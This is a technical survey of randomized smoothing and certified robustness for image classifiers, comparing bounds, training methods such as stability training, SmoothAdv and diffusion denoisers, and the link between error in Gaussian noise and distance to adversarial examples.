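All these averages are pessimistic when the errors are concentrated on a few pictures. If f is always wrong on 1% of pictures and never wrong on the others, a Gaussian single-draw classifier has 1% error under any attack, because the noise around an attacked version of one of the other pictures cannot land where f is wrong.

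### The additive bound

Pinot and colleagues also bound the increase in error directly:

R_adv − R ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (average of e^(−H)),

where H is the Shannon entropy of the label distribution on a picture. It is zero if every noisy copy gets the same label and largest if all labels are equally likely.

The proof compares a label drawn on the original picture with one drawn independently on the attacked picture. The increase in error is at most the probability that the two labels differ. By Jensen's inequality, they agree with probability at least e^(−D−H), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Gaussian noise, the bound can therefore use the Rényi divergence of order 1, with ε = r²/(2σ²).

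The bound is loose because two independent draws can disagree even without an attack. For a picture with label probabilities of 90% and 10%, the bound allows an accuracy loss of 27.8 points under an attack of size zero. For probabilities of 99% and 1% and an attack of size σ, it allows a loss of 42.7 points, while the true maximum is 8.2.

The additive bound is informative when the attack is small compared with σ and noise rarely changes the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose f is always wrong on 30% of pictures and always right on the rest, and the attack has size σ/2. The additive bound allows the error to increase by 11.8 points, while the exact formula applied to the average error allows 19.0. Applying the exact formula to each picture separately would allow no increase. The additive bound is convenient because estimating H doesn't require the correct labels.

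### Experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet

Pinot and colleagues trained networks with noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 categories) and ImageNet, and kept the noise at test time. Their attacks averaged over 80 noise draws at each step to find image changes that generally work across draws. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so noise and attack sizes are twice those on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

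The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Noise and standard deviation | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 38.4% |
| Gaussian, 0.01 | 95.4% | 19.3% | 29.4% | 40.8% |
| Gaussian, 0.5 | 82.4% | 44.8% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| Laplace, 0.01 | 95.5% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 38.9% |
| Laplace, 0.5 | 84.6% | 46.4% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Heavy noise lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 to 13 points but raises accuracy under attack by much more. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy falls further, from 79.1% to 55.3% under Gaussian noise of 0.5.

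The accuracies under attack are probably too high. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with Gaussian noise of 0.5, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 40.8% after 10 steps, 37.4% after 15 and 30.8% after 20, so the attack was still improving when it stopped. According to the paper, averaging over many more draws would also weaken its results. The likely overestimate affects the paper's comparison with adversarial training too. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 45.6% with adversarial training and 56.6% with Gaussian noise of 0.32, at about the same ordinary accuracy.

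The theorems also don't explain the ℓ∞ results. The ℓ∞ attack can change every value by 0.06, so on CIFAR-10 the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 3.3, or 6.7σ for the heaviest noise. At that distance the worst-case error is practically 100%.

The guarantees don't depend on the quality of any attack. In 2021 Pinot and colleagues reported a guaranteed accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, with over 82% accuracy without an attack. The formulas roughly reproduce this guarantee for σ = 0.5. If accuracy without an attack is 82.4%, the total variation bound guarantees 44.1%, the exact worst case 47.2% and the multiplicative Rényi bound only 31.1%. The Rényi bound is therefore the weakest of the three at the error rates these networks have.

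The vote does better against the same attack. With noise and an attack both of size 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% accuracy using a network that was right on only 77% of clean pictures. The networks differ, but one would expect the vote to score higher because it corrects the occasional wrong draw.

On ImageNet, Pinot and colleagues compared a network with Gaussian noise of 0.1 to an earlier adversarially trained network. The noisy network had lower ordinary accuracy (62.5% versus 73.9%) but higher accuracy under the ℓ2 attack (30.1% versus 10.0%). Under the ℓ∞ attack, its accuracy was 6.1%, versus 23.9% for the adversarially trained network.

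## Stability training: raising a certificate by training in noise

Every certified radius grows with p_A, so a defender can keep the same formula and get a larger radius by training the base classifier to make fewer mistakes on noisy images. Li and colleagues did this with stability training, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2016 to make image classifiers less sensitive to noise.

### The stability loss

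Noise training gives the network a noisy picture and its correct label. Stability training keeps the ordinary loss on the clean picture x, and adds a penalty if the output changes when Gaussian noise turns x into x′. If P(y|x) is the probability that the network's output layer assigns to label y, the full loss is

ordinary loss on x − γ · Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x′),

where the sum runs over the labels and γ sets the weight of the penalty.

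The penalty is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. It equals the entropy of the clean output plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the clean output from the noisy one, so it is small when the outputs agree and the network is confident. Suppose the output is 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" on the clean picture, but 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" on a noisy copy. The penalty is 0.55 before weighting. It drops to 0.33 if the noisy output matches the clean one, and to 0.06 if both outputs become 99% "cat" and 1% "dog".

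The penalty doesn't use the correct label. If the network calls a clean picture of a dog "cat", the penalty pushes its predictions for the noisy copies towards "cat" as well, and only the ordinary loss pushes the network towards "dog". Noise training would push the prediction for each noisy copy directly towards "dog". But with stability training, the network still learns its labels from clean pictures, which is an advantage. A reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper notes that Zheng and colleagues found that noise training underfits by comparison.

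Neither method maximises p_A itself. The certificate depends only on the label assigned to each noisy copy, so a copy classified as "cat" with 51% probability counts as much as one with 99%.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The networks were small, with three layers for MNIST and seven convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. On MNIST with σ = 0.7, the smoothed classifier was right on at least 51% of images under any ℓ2 attack smaller than 1.4. The Rényi formula gives this radius, and the tight formula would extend it to about 1.7 with the same network.

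Li and colleagues compared their results with those of Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), whose method in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* doesn't use noise. It computes a bound on how far any permitted change to the input can move the network's output, and trains the network to keep that bound small. Wong, Metzen and colleagues also build cascades of networks. After training one network, they remove the training pictures it can certify and train the next network on the rest. At test time, the first network that can certify its own label gives the answer.

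| Method | MNIST, radius 1.58 | MNIST, no attack | CIFAR-10, radius 0.14 | CIFAR-10, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Stability training with noise | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Li and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 radius of 36.00, which is on the 0–255 pixel scale and equals 36/255, or about 0.14, on the 0–1 scale. They say they rescale attack sizes to the 0–1 scale, which is true of the MNIST radius, 1.58, but not of this one.

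Another NeurIPS reviewer could not find some of the competitor's numbers in the original paper. In their reply, Li and colleagues admitted two mistakes, both of which overstated the competitor's accuracy. The single network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be 52%, not 53.0%, and the cascade's accuracy without an attack should be 58.8%, not 68.8%. The table above uses the corrected values, but the revised paper still prints the wrong ones. On MNIST, however, the best cascade of Wong and colleagues certifies 75.6%, slightly more than the 74.6% in the comparison.

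The radii come from Wong and colleagues, who wanted ℓ2 balls with about the same volume as the ℓ∞ balls in their main experiments. They multiply the ℓ∞ size by √(d/π), where d is the number of coordinates. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, this gives 1.58. For CIFAR-10, they use 36/255, which matches the rule for 1,024 pixels and an ℓ∞ size of 2/255. But each of those pixels has three colour values, so d should be 3,072 and the radius about 0.25, much larger than the 36/255 (about 0.14) used in the comparison.

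On CIFAR-10, stability training is more accurate both with and without an attack. On MNIST, the cascade certifies more images but misclassifies nearly a fifth of images when there is no attack. The 69.0% is also hard to reconcile with the 51% at radius 1.4, because a classifier's certified accuracy can't rise with the radius. Presumably the two figures come from different noise levels.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues plotted their certified accuracy against PixelDP's, and theirs was clearly higher.

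### The bound or the training?

Training alone cannot explain the gain over PixelDP at large radii, although the reviewer suspected that it explained most of it. PixelDP can certify a radius of at most 0.57σ, which is 0.40 at σ = 0.7, so no amount of training would let it certify a radius of 1.4 at that noise level. That would require a σ of about 2.5, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

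The ℓ1 experiments that Lin and colleagues report as baselines separate the two effects more fully. They measure certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, with Laplace noise and ordinary sampling.

| Radius formula | Without noise training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 10.6% | 55.7% |
| Teng, Lee and Yuan | 12.8% | 60.4% |

Noise training adds more than 45 points with either formula, while switching to the better formula adds 2 to 5. At radius 2.0, the two formulas give nearly equal results after noise training (17.0% and 16.3%). The formula matters more under Gaussian noise, where PixelDP's radius is capped at a low value. But once the formula is reasonable, most of the remaining gain has to come from training.

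Two reviewers also asked for a comparison with Cohen and colleagues, whose tight radius had appeared before the submission deadline. One of the reviewers would have recommended rejection if the results had been worse. Li and colleagues replied that the other paper was a follow-up to their own, which they had released earlier, and that it improved their bound only "by a small margin". They argued that stability training mattered more than the tighter formula, and supported this with a CIFAR-10 plot in which their certified accuracy was higher than Cohen and colleagues', even though their formula was looser.

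Cohen and colleagues proved that no radius larger than theirs is possible at a fixed p_A. The result surprised the reviewer, but it is consistent with that proof because better training raises p_A. At p_A = 0.9 their tight radius is 1.28σ, and the Rényi formula gives the same radius at a p_A of about 0.943. Training therefore has to remove a little over 40% of the base classifier's mistakes under noise to make up for the looser formula.

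The reviewer concluded that the field would benefit most from combining stability training with the tight radius, and that the paper should focus on training even though stability training was not new. This advice is sensible, since the tight formula takes no extra work to use. The area chair judged the novelty of Li and colleagues' paper as if the competing paper did not exist, but told them to cite and discuss it.

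The revised paper cites its own curves as evidence that stability training works better than noise training, but it describes the baseline only as the bound "without stability training". If the baseline network was trained on clean images, the curves show that some form of training for noise helps, but not that stability training helps more than noise training.

### Attacks with and without noise at test time

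Li and colleagues also attacked their classifier and compared it with TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training at the time. The TRADES loss has the same structure as the stability loss but uses an attacked picture instead of a noisy one. TRADES has to search for that picture at every training step, whereas stability training only needs a single random draw of noise. According to the reply to reviewers, training a CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card took more than five days with TRADES and eight hours with stability training.

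The attacks on the noisy classifier used gradients averaged over many noise draws, to make the test fair. Stability training did slightly worse than TRADES against small attacks and better against large ones. More noise likewise reduced accuracy under small attacks and increased it under large ones.

Li and colleagues disagreed with the reviewer about which attacks matter more. They argued that an attacker will always use the largest change that escapes notice. The reviewer answered that as the radius grows, it becomes less certain that every change within it escapes notice. This objection is reasonable on MNIST, where Wong and colleagues put the smallest ℓ2 distance between any two digits at 3.24 or a little more, so an attack of 1.6 can take a picture about halfway to another digit.

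Accuracy under these attacks was well above the certified accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that either their bound is loose or stronger attacks would lower accuracy further. Both are likely, because the Rényi radius is known to be too small and the ℓ∞ attack took only 20 steps. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Pinot and colleagues, a similar attack was still becoming more effective after 20 steps. A reviewer asked for an attack with 1,000 steps from 20 random starting points, and Li and colleagues promised to add it.

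As a control, Li and colleagues also ran the network they had certified with σ = 0, so that it classified each picture without noise, and found it vulnerable. Stability training had made the network accurate in noise, but the protection came from the noise and the vote. This is consistent with the formula, in which the certified radius is proportional to σ and is therefore zero when σ is zero. Li and colleagues explicitly don't claim that stability training alone makes a network robust. They point to Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence with a similar penalty and no noise at test time, which later attacks broke.

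Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that noise training alone gives a network some resistance to attack.

Gao and colleagues also offer a reason why noise lowers accuracy on clean pictures. They prove that beyond a certain noise level, a network cannot fit some labellings of the training set that it could fit without noise. This narrows the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new pictures, partly because training accuracy falls.

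### Training against attacks on the vote

Later methods kept the Gaussian certificate and changed the training. SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues published in 2019, looks for changes that fool the smoothed classifier rather than the base classifier. It averages the network's output over noisy copies of a picture, changes the picture to make that average worse, and then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed picture. Salman and colleagues described the method in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers as a careful combination of noise training and adversarial training.

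MACER, from 2020, includes the certified radius in the training objective. Consistency regularisation, also from 2020, is close to stability training. It penalises the divergence between the network's average output over noisy copies of a picture and its output on each copy, as well as the entropy of the average output. The stability loss has the same two parts with equal weights, but compares the output on each noisy copy with the output on the clean picture instead of the average.

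Another approach, denoised smoothing, also from 2020, applies smoothing to a pretrained classifier without changing it, by putting a denoising network in front. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. The denoiser worked best when trained with a stability loss, which penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on the denoised and clean images.

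In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model, which can already remove noise because it generates pictures that way. Such a model is trained on mixtures √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where x is a picture, ε is standard Gaussian noise and a ranges from 1 down towards 0. To denoise a picture with smoothing noise of level σ, one sets a = 1/(1 + σ²) to match the ratio of noise to picture, then multiplies the noisy picture by √a. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. The model then estimates the noise and subtracts it in one step, which is faster than the usual gradual process and lets fewer errors build up.

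Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. At high noise levels, the classifier therefore gets pictures unlike those it trained on. Carlini and colleagues had dealt with this by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tune on denoised pictures, but they first adjust the noise, usually in a single gradient step, to make those pictures harder to classify.

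They compare certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for these methods, all with the same type of classifier:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Consistency | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| Denoised smoothing | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
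| Diffusion denoiser, off the shelf | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Many of these values come from the methods' own papers, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the large gaps are clear enough. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 has more than doubled since 2019 with the same formula and kind of noise. SmoothAdv is still the best at the two smaller radii.

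### ImageNet results and the cost of a certificate

In 2019, the best method certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Diffusion denoisers and larger pretrained classifiers have since raised that percentage considerably.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, off the shelf | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
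| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

About half of the gain at radius 0.5 comes from pretrained models that were not adapted to smoothing. The last three rows are imprecise because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 test images. With 74 successes out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 82%. Their method beats the fine-tuned version at every radius they tested, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

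All these systems use one noise level for every picture, although some pictures tolerate much more noise than others. Choosing σ separately for each picture is risky because an attacker might change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with a second smoothed classifier, which picks σ for each picture and certifies a radius within which that choice can't change. The main classifier then uses this σ to certify its own label. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities are added.

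On ImageNet, the system of Sun and colleagues certifies 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. These are relative gains of 9% to 17% over an earlier method that also adapts the noise. But in the same tests, an off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 scored higher, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The fixed system can't certify anything at radius 2.0, where the adaptive one reaches 17.0%. So on ImageNet, the adaptive system covers a wider range of radii but is less accurate at the three smaller ones.

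Certification still takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a second network to predict the label frequencies directly, then uses a calibration set to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead use a test that takes little compute to decide whether to approve a picture's label. They calibrate it so that, on average over future pictures, an attacker can change the label of an approved picture in at most 5% of cases. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, the test approves 56.1% of pictures, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. It needs 51 network runs per picture instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 are for the vote that determines the label. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the 5% is an average and the errors may be concentrated in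 one kind of picture.

### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certificates do not yet amount to security. They worry that people will hear the word "guarantee" and stop using other protections, which would make certification "security theater".

Part of their argument is that certificates don't cover some attacks. A slight rotation of a picture looks harmless but can be a large change in the ℓ2 norm. They add that certified radii are often too small to rule out even invisible changes. On ImageNet, for example, even a radius of 1.0 doesn't cover a change of one step on the 0–255 scale to every colour value.

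A radius also means little without knowledge of the data. Cullen and colleagues note that, depending on the dataset, either none or all of the other clean pictures may lie within a distance of 2 from a given picture. A company can't learn from standard benchmarks which is true of its own data.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. This would hinder outsiders who can only submit images, but it would do little against the attacker that smoothing papers usually assume, who has the network and the noise level and can therefore compute the radius.

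Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security, but they expect the false confidence it creates to outweigh the benefit of partial protection. They base this mainly on a comparison with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can end up as advertising. They have no data on how people who deploy certified classifiers behave.

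## Predicting the nearest error from the error rate in noise

The certificates in the previous sections cover the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, but the accuracy of f in noise may still indicate how easy f is to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes the strongest case for this view. It argues that adversarial examples and errors in random noise are the same phenomenon. If a network misclassifies even 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, there should be an error very close to the picture itself.

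### The half-space formula

Suppose f labels a picture x correctly, and the errors around x fill everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d. As in the tight Gaussian certificate, only the noise in the direction of the boundary matters, so f is wrong whenever a normal variable with standard deviation σ exceeds d. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for the distance gives

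d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The number of coordinates n doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines the typical length of the noise, which is σ√n. In three dimensions that length is 0.17. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. Noise of that length causes an error 1% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the direction needs a change only 1/24 as long.

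Nearly all noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the picture. (Ford and colleagues give the radius as σ in their text, but a figure caption gives it correctly.) Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is very close to any plane through its centre. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface of the CIFAR-10 sphere is only about 4% of the radius from the centre.

Reducing the error rate moves the nearest error outwards only slowly, as these distances for σ = 0.1 show.

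| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Real networks are far from the bottom of this table. In a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. They calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

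In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already worked out the effect of dimension. They start at an image and move in a random direction until the label changes. In n dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of about 1/√n perpendicular to a flat boundary, so the distance to the boundary in that direction is about √n times the shortest distance.

They also consider an attacker who can choose any change within a random m-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one that causes an error. If m is 1% of n, the attacker can find an error about ten times as far away as the nearest one.

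Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks with 1,000 pictures each, and the measured distances averaged 0% to 10% above the prediction. But their smallest subspaces had a hundredth of the dimensions, or about 1,500 on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test purely random noise. Their proof also covers curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very small. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be more than 15,000 times its distance from the picture.

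### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula with Gaussian noise. For each test image, they looked for the σ at which f misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then estimated the distance to the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack that takes many small steps and stays within a set distance of the original. If the half-space model were exact, the distance would be 2.33 times that σ.

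Ford and colleagues used three CIFAR-10 networks (one ordinary, one trained with noise and one trained adversarially) and two ImageNet networks (one ordinary and one trained with noise). They plotted medians over groups of 50 pictures, and most of the pictures lay close to the predicted line.

Noise training and adversarial training each increased, on average, both the σ that a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on σ, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Ranking these networks by noise accuracy alone would therefore underrate adversarial training.

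The fit is probably less exact than the plot suggests. PGD can miss nearer errors, so the distances it finds may be too large. It also searched only up to a distance of 1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.43 in the formula, so the plot doesn't show whether the formula holds for pictures that tolerate more noise. The median over 50 pictures also doesn't show how much individual pictures vary.

An ImageNet picture of a panda shows how large the variation can be. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024. If the indri region were a half-space at that distance, it would contain 38% of the noisy copies.

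In a CIFAR-10 example, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, about twice the paper's printed prediction of 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for the stated error rate of 0.21% and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1%, so the paper has probably misplaced a decimal point.

A different experiment supports the half-space model more directly. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.05 to one CIFAR-10 picture. The noisy copies lay about 2.8 from the original, and f misclassified about 1.7% of them. The average of many of these misclassified copies was only 0.33 from the original, and f still misclassified it. This is expected for a half-space, because the errors are all shifted towards the boundary, while the rest of the noise cancels out. The nearest error that PGD found for this picture was at a distance of 0.12, and the formula predicts 0.11.

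### Why a boundary that isn't flat can still fit

The boundary around a picture can't be a single plane. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) searched for the nearest errors around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. If the boundary were flat, any direction perpendicular to the shortest path would run parallel to it and never reach it. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each picture, so even a separate flat boundary for each label would explain at most nine of these perpendicular directions.

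The formula is still roughly right with many boundaries, though. If 50 flat boundaries in perpendicular directions, all at the same distance, give a total error rate of 1%, each accounts for about 0.02% and lies 3.54σ away. That is only about one and a half times the 2.33σ for a single boundary, because the distance depends weakly on the error rate.

This may help explain why the adversarially trained network in the experiment by Ford and colleagues followed the half-space line worst, even though Paiton and colleagues find that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. Adversarial training also puts a wider variety of wrong labels around most pictures. Several flat boundaries at similar distances would put the nearest error farther away than predicted for one, as it was for this network. Another possible reason is that Paiton and colleagues measure curvature close to the picture, whereas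 the noisy copies land much farther out.

### The isoperimetric inequality

For noisy pictures there is a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. Let E be any set of errors that has probability μ below ½ under Gaussian noise around x. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for every distance r,

P(a noisy copy of x lies within r of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ),

with equality if E is a half-space. The right side reaches ½ at r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies have an error within that distance, whatever the network.

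The inequality takes its name from the problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, for which the best shape is a disc. With Gaussian probability instead of area, the best shape is a half-space. Among error sets with the same probability, a half-space gains the least probability if one extends the set by r in every direction.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved a similar theorem for artificial data on a high-dimensional sphere, linking any model's test error to the average distance to its nearest error. Networks with very different architectures, trained on that data, all came close to the theoretical optimum.

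Ford and colleagues checked how close real networks come to the Gaussian bound. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, ran 200 steps of PGD on each copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum that the error rate allows. Making noisy pictures much harder to attack would therefore require a lower error rate in noise. PGD gives upper estimates of the distances, so the networks may be further below the bound than they appear.

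The theorem applies to the median noisy picture, not the clean one. Suppose f is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is longer than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the half-space formula predicts an error 0.23 from the clean picture, but the nearest error is 5.71 away. The median noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture and so about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires.

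The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error, which makes a classifier look safer than it is. For the one-dimensional classifier in the introduction, the predicted distance is more than a hundred times the true distance.

### The same number as an upper and a lower bound

The distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) equals σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), which is also the certified Gaussian radius of g when p_A = 1 − μ. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.233. It is an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy of a picture to the nearest error of f, and a lower bound on the length of an attack on the clean picture that changes the label of g.

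To see why the same expression appears twice, suppose an attacker adds a change δ of length r to the picture. For every error set with probability μ around x,

Suppose f is wrong on a noisy copy of x with probability μ, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Then, for any shift δ of ℓ₂ length at most r, P(f is wrong on a noisy copy of x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ) ≤ P(a noisy copy of x lies within r of an error), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

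The left inequality is the Neyman–Pearson bound behind the certificate, and the right one is the isoperimetric inequality. In the left one, the attacker has to add the same δ to every noisy copy, while in the right one the attacker can choose a different change for each copy after seeing the noise.

If the errors fill a half-space, the best change is the same for every copy, so all three quantities are equal when δ points straight at the boundary. The middle quantity reaches ½ at r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

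### Noise as a check on defences

If robustness to noise and robustness to attack are correlated, a defence that works against attacks should also improve accuracy under random noise, which is much easier to measure. Computing adversarial accuracy exactly is intractable for large networks. Running an attack instead can mislead, because the attack may fail only because the defence hides the gradients it needs, whereas adding random noise requires no gradients.

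Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, denoising, and randomly resizing and padding the picture. None of the defences improved this accuracy, so a noise test would have warned their inventors early.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends Gaussian noise of increasing strength as a test for defences that claim to improve robustness in general. It also suggests small rotations and common corruptions such as blur. It advises developers not to train on these tests, because that would defeat their purpose. Training on noise, for example, directly raises accuracy under noise, but Ford and colleagues found that it improved robustness to attack only moderately.

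Random noise can also reveal a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size on each picture. If any of these changes causes an error that a gradient attack missed, the attack needs fixing. Finding no errors this way is much weaker evidence, since even a million random changes will almost always miss an error that occurs one time in a billion.

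### An MNIST network that fails the noise test

A defence can fail the noise test and still withstand the attacks it was built for. Ford and colleagues found that a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network is robust to small ℓ∞ changes but less accurate than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
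| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise in the data's 100 main directions | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to threshold its input. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can remove any change smaller than about 0.5 by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes almost 5% of the pixels past that threshold, or about 37 in each picture.

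The half-space formula fails when a network thresholds its input. Suppose a network rounds every pixel, and the picture has only pure black and white pixels. The network's output can't change until at least one pixel crosses the threshold, so there is no error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If this network misclassified 21.8% of the noisy copies, as the real one did on average, the formula would predict an error at a distance of 0.23.

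Ford and colleagues regard this network as overfitted to one way of measuring changes. That seems fair, because its poor accuracy in noise is a real weakness. But because a defence can overfit in this way, a bad result in the noise test doesn't prove that it fails against its intended attack.

### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

Ford and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that better adversarial robustness should accompany better performance on realistic corruptions. Their results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, only partly support this. The average in the first row leaves out Gaussian noise, and the last two columns give the level of noise used in training.

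| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training, 0.1 | Noise training, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Most severe contrast loss | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of training help a lot against speckle noise but badly hurt accuracy in fog and low contrast. With the heavier training noise, even the average accuracy is lower than the ordinary network's.

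*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by spatial frequency. High-frequency patterns change sharply from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency ones change gradually across the picture. Gaussian noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than natural pictures do. Noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to rely more on low frequencies, where most of the corruption from fog and contrast loss lies.

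To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed ℓ2 size at different frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two at the lowest frequencies, but did far worse than them at high frequencies.

The explanation is incomplete, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, which should have helped it in fog. Its accuracy in the most severe fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

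Even robustness to Gaussian noise can be narrow. A noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise in the benchmark. Its accuracy was 10% when Ford and colleagues used the published, JPEG-compressed versions of the same pictures. People find it hard to see any difference between the two versions.

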